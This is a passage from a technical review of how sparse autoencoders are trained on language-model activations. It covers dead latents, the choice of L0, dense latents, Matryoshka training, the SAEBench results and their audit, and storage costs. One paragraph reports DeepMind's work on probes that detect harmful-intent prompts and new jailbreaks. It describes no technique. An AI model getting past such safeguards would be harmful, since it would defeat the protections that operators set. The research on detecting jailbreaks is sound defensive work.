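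More recent experiments with and without AuxK show large effects even in much narrower autoencoders. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained autoencoders with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings, which represent whole passages as vectors for medical search. AuxK cut the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% at $k = 64$ and from 14% to 2% at $k = 128$. Without AuxK, raising $k$ to 256 lowered the share to 4%, because more latents get a gradient from each input. These figures are averages over three random seeds, and the number of dead latents at $k = 64$ with AuxK varied widely between seeds.

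*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B on 50 million tokens without AuxK. It compared the standard encoder with one that scores latents by cosine similarity, so that the length of the activation vector matters less.

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Dead, standard scoring | Dead, cosine scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

With AuxK on, both kinds had almost no dead latents. Changing how the encoder scores latents prevented many deaths, but much less reliably than AuxK. The runs were short, so some dead latents might have revived with more training.

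For a wide autoencoder, the evidence favours using both approaches. The transpose initialisation adds no compute and improves reconstruction in any case, while AuxK increases compute by about a tenth. Anthropic's pre-activation loss may serve the same purpose as AuxK with less compute, but nobody has published a direct comparison of the two.

### Whether the extra latents are useful

A low dead count would mean little if the revived latents fired on noise. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues tested this indirectly on GPT-2 Small in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). They gave ReLU autoencoders pairs of sentences containing the same word, such as "space" meaning outer space or a gap, and checked whether the most active latent differed when the meaning did. Autoencoders trained with an auxiliary loss had fewer dead latents and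 higher accuracy, precision and recall. The paper calls this loss ghost gradients, but its definition matches AuxK. By default, the researchers trained on text from the same dataset as the test, so the gain may be smaller for autoencoders trained on general text.

Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders on ESM3 and counted how many of 187 known biological concepts at least one latent could identify well. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents covered 100 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 covered 73. Centring, which helps keep latents from dying, therefore improved coverage more than quadrupling the width did. But live latents are not always useful. In another run, rescaling each token's activations lowered the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but the autoencoder covered fewer concepts than the baseline.

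*Size Doesn't Matter* supports the same conclusion. In its main comparison, AuxK kept at least 99% of latents alive under both scoring rules, and reconstruction was nearly equal. The cosine-scored autoencoders still did 14.6% better when simple classifiers had to recognise concepts from a few latents.

All of these tests score whole autoencoders, so they don't distinguish revived latents from those that never died. A revived latent might capture a feature that the others had missed, or it might only free another latent to become more specific. To find out, a trainer would have to record which latents AuxK revived and score them separately, against latents that never died and fire equally often.

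## How many latents should fire, and whether frequent ones are a fault

A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active, and the rates of all latents add up to L0. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens contributes 0.3 to L0. Researchers disagree about whether L0 has a correct value and whether dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens, are a training defect.

### Different tests favour different counts

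Gao and colleagues varied $k$ on GPT-2 Small and tested the latents on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent's pre-activation separately and kept the best result. The scores improved as $k$ rose and then got worse. Anthropic, summarising these results, put the best range at 64 to 128 active latents. Gao and colleagues also removed one latent at a time and measured how few output tokens this affected. Anthropic put the best range for that test at 128 to 256. Explanations based on simple token patterns worked better with fewer active latents.

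Classification and removal scores were both worse at $k = 512$. That is two thirds of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so the autoencoder can reconstruct activations without learning much structure. The latents also become dense. With 2,048 latents, the average one fires on a quarter of all tokens. Token-pattern explanations score well there trivially, because a description that matches almost every token is nearly right for a latent that fires on almost every token.

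### Why too small a budget mixes features

*Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value and that setting it too low may do more harm than setting it too high. Its experiments use artificial data built from known features, so the true L0 is the average number of active features. The smallest experiment has five features at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, for a true L0 of 2. One of the five is correlated with the other four.

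A BatchTopK autoencoder, which applies its budget to a whole batch, recovered all five features at an L0 of 2. At an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution, where the researchers had initialized it. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation between the two features.

The paper's two-feature example shows why. The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. Only $f_1$ is present on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The autoencoder has two latents but can use at most one per input.

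| Decoder directions | Error, $f_1$ alone | Error, both present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ and $f_2$ | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows come from the paper, and the third is calculated the same way. The correct dictionary does worst because it misses $f_2$ whenever both features are present. The last dictionary gets a perfect score on the measure that training uses, but it has no latent that represents $f_2$ alone.

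The same thing happened with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to 5 active latents had an error of 4.88. Every latent in the trained autoencoder mixed features. An autoencoder trained at an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

Below the true L0, a wrong dictionary scores better on the sparsity-fidelity frontier than the right one, so the frontier is an unreliable way to compare training methods there. If language models behave like the artificial data, some of the gains reported for newer activation functions at low L0 could come from mixing features more effectively.

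*Sparse but Wrong* also proves that, for a TopK autoencoder without biases, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more than $k$ active features. If inputs have 11 active features on average, many have more than 11, so training would still push ordinary TopK with $k = 11$ to mix features. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can avoid this because they let the number of active latents vary between inputs. The researchers expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK as well, but their theorem implies that TopK should do somewhat worse.

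The proof implies that latents should pick up positive components of other features even when the features are independent, but in the experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix at all, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average contribution of whatever the autoencoder leaves out. Each latent then has to correct only for correlations.

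### Looking for the right count in a language model

No one knows the true features of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure, the average similarity between decoder vectors:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

If many latents absorb part of the same common feature, their decoder vectors point in more similar directions and $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rises. On the 50-feature data, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

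The researchers then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens each. In both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on the sparse probing benchmark peaked near the same L0. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

These figures are roughly in line with the earlier GPT-2 results. An L0 of 200 is about 9% of the residual stream's width in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama, and an L0 of 64 to 128 is 8–17% in GPT-2 Small. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and the two studies used different classifiers.

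$c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200. The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked on artificial data but took a lot of tuning on language models.

The best L0 also depends on the number of latents in the autoencoder, so a subject model has no single correct value. When an autoencoder had only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. An average L0 may also be wrong for individual latents. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

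In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 improved reconstruction but had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. This is in tension with the argument that a low L0 corrupts nearly every latent, which would lead us to expect higher scores as L0 rises. However, the suite's L0 targets stop at 150, and an automated explainer could easily overlook a small component of an unrelated feature.

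Researchers could test for the mixing more directly by picking pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, estimating a direction for each from labelled text, and measuring how much of one concept's direction appears in the other's latent as L0 changes. *Sparse but Wrong* predicts a negative component that disappears near the correct L0. If it disappeared at the L0 where probing and steering also work best, across several layers and widths, that would be strong evidence that a correct value exists. The choice of L0 would instead depend on what the autoencoder is for if each use had its own best value.

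### Whether training keeps to the chosen count

TopK always gives the L0 the trainer sets, but a learned threshold may not. Baker and Li (2025) tested both in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* by adding random noise to every pre-activation before the active latents were selected. They hoped the noise would produce more general features. They trained the JumpReLU version with a penalty for deviating from a target of 256 active latents, and set $k = 256$ for TopK.

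The experiment used a one-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and autoencoders with 2,048 latents. In the table, overlap is the number of latents chosen in both of two noisy passes over the same token, divided by the number chosen in at least one. Two random choices of 256 latents would give an overlap of 0.067.

| Initial noise | TopK variance explained | TopK overlap | JumpReLU L0 | JumpReLU variance explained | JumpReLU overlap |
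|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | – | 270 | 0.921 | – |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.29 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.71 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.17 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.72 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.11 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.55 |
| 0.368 | 0.351 | 0.09 | 203 | 0.467 | 0.32 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.08 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.26 |

The number of active latents in JumpReLU was about 5% above its target at low noise, rose to 30% above it as noise increased, then fell to less than half the target. Baker and Li attribute the fall to noise pushing pre-activations below the threshold faster than the penalty could lower the threshold. TopK kept exactly 256 latents throughout, but under heavy noise it selected an almost entirely different set on each pass because its cutoff falls among near-ties. In a TopK autoencoder trained without noise, the typical gap between the last latent selected and the first one rejected was 0.0001, about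 500 times smaller than the weakest noise Baker and Li tested.

Holding the count fixed therefore did not protect the code. At the highest noise level, JumpReLU explained more variance with 122 latents than TopK did with 256. But standard recipes do not add noise like this, and an L0 of half the stream's dimensions is far higher than normal. For ordinary training, the main lesson is that trainers who use a learned threshold should check the final L0 instead of assuming that it matches the target.

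### The 2024 comparison of frequent latents

Dense latents became a concern when the newer methods replaced the L1 penalty. In its June 2024 comparison, Anthropic counted how many latents fired on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of tokens.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
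| ReLU with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK had a larger number of frequent latents than the L1 baseline at both thresholds, even with about half the L0. The Gated autoencoder had more than the baseline did only at the lower threshold. Both thresholds are well below 10%, so most of these latents are not dense in the usual sense.

Anthropic's researchers scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which run each came from. They gave up to five points for how consistently a latent's examples fit a pattern and up to five for how complex the pattern was. They saw no difference between the methods, though they warned that a few unintelligible latents could shift the averages. They hid the weakest activations because these would have revealed the method, so the test covers only moderate and strong ones.

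An automated test of 200 to 250 latents per run gave a similar result. It generated an explanation for each latent, used it to predict the latent's activations, and correlated the predictions with the real values. A Gated run and the TopK run with $k = 20$ scored as well as an L1 run that had a much higher squared error. Anthropic cautioned that the newer methods produce fewer weak activations, which may make their latents easier to predict.

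Neither test singled out the most frequent latents, so Anthropic inspected those separately. In a run with 256,000 latents and $k = 20$ on an 18-layer model, these latents looked acceptable. With $k = 100$, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that trainers should aim for a lower L0. *Sparse but Wrong* favours a higher L0 for Gemma, about 200, which is twice the setting at which Anthropic saw the uninterpretable latents. A trainer who lowers L0 to remove dense latents may cause the remaining latents to mix features.

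### The case that dense latents are real

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training process or from the activations themselves. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

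So dense latents reflect something in the activations. But the experiment doesn't show whether it matters to the subject model, because any direction with large and constant variation would give the same result. The evidence that dense latents are meaningful comes from a classification of those in Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

| Kind of latent | What it follows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
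| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Steering changes what the model writes about |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model's prediction is | Removing the direction changes that uncertainty |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
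| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts firing fairly well |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variation | Close alignment, but no clear meaning |

One would expect a model to track several of these properties on every token, but the context-binding latents are stranger. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such latents and used another model to judge whether the output matched passages on which the latent had fired. The verdict was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. A latent like this seems to mark whichever topic is current, so a fixed label would misdescribe it even though it has a function.

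Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. They also note that dense latents fire together so often that an autoencoder can reconstruct their subspace from the wrong set of directions. Their title therefore overstates the evidence about dense latents as a whole.

### Why dense latents come in pairs

Most latents that fire on over 30% of tokens have a partner pointing the opposite way. Sun and colleagues score this for latent $i$, with encoder vector $v_i$ and decoder vector $w_i$, as

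$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(v_i, v_j)\,\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Two latents with exactly opposite encoder and decoder vectors score $(-1)(-1) = 1$. Most of the very frequent latents scored above 0.9. Identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers did not observe any.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives such pairs from the loss. For a single varying number, the best ReLU autoencoder has one latent if the number is usually zero and two opposite latents if it is not. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so one latent covers values above the decoder bias and the other covers values below it. With an L1 penalty, the total activation is smallest when the bias sits at the median, so each latent is active on at most half of the tokens. The pairs disappear with an activation function that allows negative values. One dense signal can therefore produce two dense latents,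 and the doubling is an artefact even if the signal is real.

### A penalty on frequency

DeepMind's researchers chose to remove dense latents. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic L0 penalty and added a second one aimed at high-frequency latents. A latent's frequency over a batch of $N$ tokens is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H\big(\pi_i(x_t) - \theta_i\big)$$

JumpReLU's straight-through estimator supplies a gradient for this, as it does for L0. The technical paper gives no formula for the added penalty. One simple form that would fit its description is

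$$\lambda_f \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(f_i - 0.1)$$

which charges nothing to a latent that fires on less than 10% of tokens. Above that rate, each firing costs an extra $\lambda_f$. Suppose the ordinary price of firing is a constant $\lambda = 0.04$, which gives a single latent a threshold of $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. With $\lambda_f = 0.12$, the threshold rises towards $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$, stopping early if the frequency drops to 10%. An activation of 0.3 is now lost, while an activation of 1.0 survives unchanged.

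McDougall and colleagues used an aggressive version of their penalty to eliminate every latent with a firing frequency above 10%, measured on 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. They separately measured how interpretability varies with frequency. A language model explained each latent from passages where it did and did not fire, then used the explanation to sort new passages. Higher-frequency latents scored slightly lower on Gemma 3 1B.

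McDougall and colleagues do not give this as a reason for the penalty, and it would be weak support for removing dense latents. The difference was small, and the suite has no latents that fire more than 10% of the time, so we can learn little from the scores about the ones that Sun and colleagues studied. A latent with a low score may also still be useful. Context-binding latents, for example, would probably score badly because no single explanation fits them across texts.

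Removing frequent latents does not remove the signal they represent from the activations. Suppose a pair of opposite latents represents position in a sentence, and each fires on 30% of tokens. If each latent could fire on at most 10% of tokens, covering the same tokens would take at least six latents. The autoencoder could divide position into six readable ranges, scatter it across hundreds of unrelated latents, or leave it in the reconstruction error.

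Comparing autoencoders trained with and without the penalty, at equal width and L0, would show what it does to dense signals. Researchers could measure how well a few latents predict position or the model's uncertainty, and how much of each signal remains in the reconstruction error. If a few latents still carried these signals, the penalty would have made them easier to read with little loss. If the signals moved into the error and delta loss rose, the autoencoder would be leaving out part of what the subject model uses.

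The unexplained dense latents need a different test. Researchers could remove each one's direction from the activations and check whether this does more damage than removing other directions of equal variance. If it doesn't, the latent would be a reasonable target for a penalty.

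## Whether the recipe changes what the features are good for

Researchers chose most of these recipes because they improve reconstruction at a given L0. But an autoencoder can do well on that measure without being useful. Gao and colleagues warn that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ would reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything about them.

Gao and colleagues got more encouraging results at practical widths. On GPT-2 Small, TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU, and single TopK latents were generally better for classifying text too. They also generated simple token patterns to predict when each latent fires. At the same width and a similar L0, the patterns for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. They take this as evidence that TopK latents fire less often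 on irrelevant text.

The move from an L1 penalty to TopK seems to have improved the latents as well as the reconstructions. Further gains in reconstruction won't necessarily improve the latents, because optimizing for sparsity can favor ones that are harder to use.

### Absorption and Matryoshka training

One such problem is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops firing on particular cases because more specific latents cover them. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because another latent responded to that name alone. Anyone using the general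 latent to find female words would miss "Lily" without knowing it.

Absorption reduces the number of active latents. Suppose commas have the activation $p + c$ and other punctuation marks have $p$, where $p$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors. An autoencoder can use one latent for $p$ and one for $c$, both of which fire on a comma. It can also turn the punctuation latent off on commas and represent them with a single latent pointing along $p + c$. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second uses one active latent on a comma instead of two.

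Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes this saving costly. The trainer picks a list $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, for example 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, and requires the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the whole activation on their own for every $m$ in the list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, w_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

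The last term is the AuxK loss for dead latents. The encoder runs once and selects the active latents from the whole dictionary. The decoder then reconstructs the activation from the active latents among the first 128, again from those among the first 512, and so on. Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so they have to cover general concepts, while later ones can specialise.

In the punctuation example, let the list contain the sizes 1 and 2, with the punctuation latent first. These are the errors on a comma:

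| Solution | Active latents | Error, first latent only | Error, both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Comma latent absorbs $p$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Nested training discourages absorption without ruling it out. Absorption adds 1 to the loss on every comma, but it can still lower the total loss if the active latent it saves reduces the loss elsewhere by more than that.

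The protection also depends on a boundary falling between the two latents. If both are among the first 128, they take part in the same reconstructions, so the extra terms don't help keep them apart. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random for each batch. With random sizes, any two latents can fall on different sides of a boundary.

On artificial data in which each specific feature appears only together with its general parent, an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the parents, even though it had as many latents as there were features. A Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true directions with only slight overlap. On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka training also reduced absorption and the overlap between decoder vectors.

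The drawback is somewhat worse reconstruction, because the full dictionary's error is only one of several terms in the loss. Training also takes a little longer, depending on how many dictionary sizes are in the list.

### SAEBench: seven recipes and eight tests

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 autoencoders to test whether better reconstruction leads to better results on other measures. They compared seven recipes: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which gradually changes the L1 penalty to approximate a count of active latents. The autoencoders had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. They were trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

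| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the subject model predicts text from reconstructions |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict where it fires |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier recognises a concept from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | How often the main latent for a first letter fails while others fill in |
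| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave its language alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether zeroing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

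Among autoencoders with 65,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth on this measure, but at an L0 between 40 and 200 it did best on five of the other seven tests: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

The ranking of other recipes also depended on the measure. P-annealing did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU was last on loss recovered, but at an L0 above 200 it was the best at detecting a concept from a single latent.

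The disagreement grew with dictionary width. For every recipe, wider dictionaries generally recovered more loss and scored higher on interpretability. But absorption got worse, and so did SCR for most recipes. With Matryoshka, absorption increased only slightly and SCR generally improved. The increase in absorption fits the explanation above, since a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one.

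### An audit of the tests

SAEBench's results depend on the reliability of its tests. Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, audited its main tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each test five times on one published autoencoder, tracked other autoencoders' scores during training, and compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

SCR and TPP failed as tests of autoencoder quality. With 500 latents zeroed, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that untrained autoencoders are better than trained ones. On the artificial data, an autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. Chanin recommends against using either test.

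The other tests were sounder but often too noisy to distinguish close scores. When a test's standard deviation between reruns, $s$, is estimated from only five runs, two single scores must differ by about $3.9\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. That is a gap of 0.035 in accuracy for the original sparse probing test with one latent, and 0.004 for a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

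Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, each from three random seeds. On several tests, a different autoencoder scored best for each seed. The average correlation between different tests' rankings of these autoencoders was only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a more varied group of BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders.

Two of Matryoshka's five wins are therefore weak evidence. The audit excluded the absorption test, which Matryoshka also won, because that test diagnoses one specific fault. RAVEL's overall score and the probing tests remain usable, though small differences in single-latent probing could be noise. SAEBench provides stronger evidence that Matryoshka differs from the flat recipes than it does for any ranking among similar flat recipes.

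Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly. Given the audit, an unreliable test could also be the reason.

### Artificial data with known features

*SynthSAEBench* avoids indirect tests by generating activations from features that the researchers chose. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is, just as a retriever is always a dog. Siblings are never active together. Some features are also correlated, and the full set ranges from very common features to very rare ones.

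The standard test uses autoencoders with 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million samples. It measures how closely each decoder vector matches a true direction and how accurately each latent detects its matching feature. The detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent fires on).

Matryoshka scored best on both measures despite reconstructing poorly, which matches its position in SAEBench. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on nearly everything. In a version with deeper trees, the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty did poorly on all measures. But it matched the true directions best when each feature's strength varied widely.

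Matching pursuit showed the opposite pattern from Matryoshka, reconstructing best but recovering the features badly. It picks latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, even improved its reconstructions while making its recovery of features worse. More flexible selection let the autoencoder exploit accidental overlaps between features. This is the clearest case of reconstruction and usefulness moving in opposite directions, because the true features are known.

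Matryoshka's lead may be partly due to the experiment's design, because nested dictionaries like Matryoshka's suit data with a tree structure. Matryoshka generally kept its lead on recovery when the researchers varied the depth of the trees and the feature correlations, frequencies and strengths, but every version of the data contained some hierarchy.

Dead latents were a bigger problem for Matryoshka autoencoders than for the others. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK had more dead latents than at higher L0, and Matryoshka had more still, even with AuxK. Ordinary AuxK trains dead latents to reduce the error of the full dictionary, but a dead latent among the first 128 needs to help reduce the much larger error left when only those 128 latents are used. Giving each prefix its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. ReLU autoencoders had no dead latents, even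 without an auxiliary loss, as long as the L1 penalty rose gradually.

The best F1 any recipe reached was about 0.88, while classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974. The classifiers had an easier task, because they covered only the 4,096 most common features and each had its own tuned threshold. Still, their score shows that a simple linear method could extract the information from the activations.

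One reason for the shortfall is that 4,096 latents are too few to give each of 16,384 features its own, so mixing features lowers the squared error. Matryoshka's small prefixes have the same problem. In the forum discussion of SAEBench by Karvonen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the method assumes, not quite correctly, that a narrow autoencoder will reconstruct parent features cleanly.

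The punctuation example shows why. Suppose a quarter of punctuation marks are commas, and the first latent has to reconstruct every punctuation mark by itself, with no decoder bias. If it points exactly along $p$, its average error is 0.25. If it points along $p + 0.3c$, the error falls to about 0.17. The small prefix therefore pulls the punctuation latent towards commas, and only the larger prefixes counteract this.

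### Concepts that lie on curves

These tests assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour, years and days of the week. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each concept lie along a curve or surface (a manifold). The days of the week, for example, form a loop.

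An autoencoder could represent such a shape compactly, with the same few latents active everywhere and their activation strengths indicating the position. It could also tile the shape, with different latents covering different parts. To tell these apart, Bhalla and colleagues picked the most helpful latents for each concept one by one and measured how much of the concept's variation they explained together.

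Bhalla and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, as well as JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, on layer 19, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents. On average, it took far more latents to represent the shape than the shape has dimensions. When the inputs were calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that fired every ten years, in response to the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. They call this fragmented, partly redundant pattern "dilution".

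The recipe affected how a shape broke up, with TopK tending to divide the space by angle and the L1 autoencoder along straight boundaries. But Bhalla and colleagues averaged their main measurement over all the architectures, so it doesn't show whether one recipe fragments concepts less than another. On artificial shapes, a compact representation was most common when $k$, the number of active latents, was about 4, and larger values led to dilution.

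Bhalla and colleagues argue that this geometry explains several earlier disappointing results. Autoencoders trained from different random seeds may tile the same shape differently, and steering with one latent may push an activation off the curve. Their evidence about steering is indirect. When they moved activations from one day's average towards the next, the subject model's predictions changed smoothly, which shows that the curve matters to those predictions. They did not test whether steering with groups of latents would repair an existing autoencoder.

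### The case against more work on recipes

The differences between recipes matter less if simpler methods beat all of them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They built classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A classifier that used only a few latents did worse than a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations. The team had expected the latent-based classifier to generalise better because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

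The latents did help the team find spurious correlations in its data, but the team thought simpler methods could probably have found them too. DeepMind set aside fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being because of the evidence as a whole, including negative results from other groups, and not because of this experiment alone.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Classifiers built on latents sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Chanin also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which simple prompting was better than sparse autoencoders for steering.

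*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chanin, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. It also reports that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data. If random features can match trained ones on a test, a small lead for one recipe on that test is weak evidence of what the autoencoder has learned.

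Gemma Scope 2 also expresses less excitement about research into new architectures, though it uses a Matryoshka loss to train its suite.

### The reply

Samuel Marks of Anthropic, another co-author of SAEBench, disputed what DeepMind's experiment tests. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly split activations into human concepts might not give classifiers that generalise better. In his view, the result counts against a general assumption about interpretability, that relying on a few sensible concepts helps a classifier. He prefers tests in which people use the meaning of latents, for example by removing gender latents from a profession classifier when they have no labelled data on gender. He conceded that simply deleting gendered words from the text works well on that task.

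One of the DeepMind researchers answered that results slightly below the linear probe would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the concept. Marks's argument explains why latents might not beat a probe, but it doesn't explain as well why they would do worse.

Others accept the negative results and think better training can still help. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post on the same experiments as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, says it is reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of sparse autoencoders if one has a promising direction, but distinguishes this from believing that current ones are great. Bussmann and colleagues point out that researchers had considered absorption a fundamental barrier, and that a simple change to the loss greatly reduced it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)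 treats the problems that remain after nested training as a reason to build on that method.

*SynthSAEBench* tested the recipes on artificial data whose features are straight directions by design, and every recipe still fell well short of a linear probe. So the training method must be responsible for at least part of the problem, and there is room to improve it. People often explain failures on language models by saying that real features may not be straight directions. Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that curved concepts are a second source of failure, which better recovery of single directions would not remove.

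The evidence favours changing what the loss rewards over further changing the activation function. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well even where the true features are known, while nested reconstruction clearly reduced absorption and improved feature recovery. No one has yet shown that this improvement is enough to close the gap to linear probes on a task like DeepMind's.

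## Training on billions of activations: storage, sharding and sparse kernels

A sparse autoencoder is a simple network, but its training data is bulky. A language model reads tokens, which take a few bytes each. An autoencoder reads activation vectors, and a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes per number. Eight billion vectors, a common amount for one autoencoder, therefore fill

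$$8\times 10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 65\ \text{terabytes}$$

This covers only one site, meaning one place in one layer of the subject model.

### Storing activations or generating them during training

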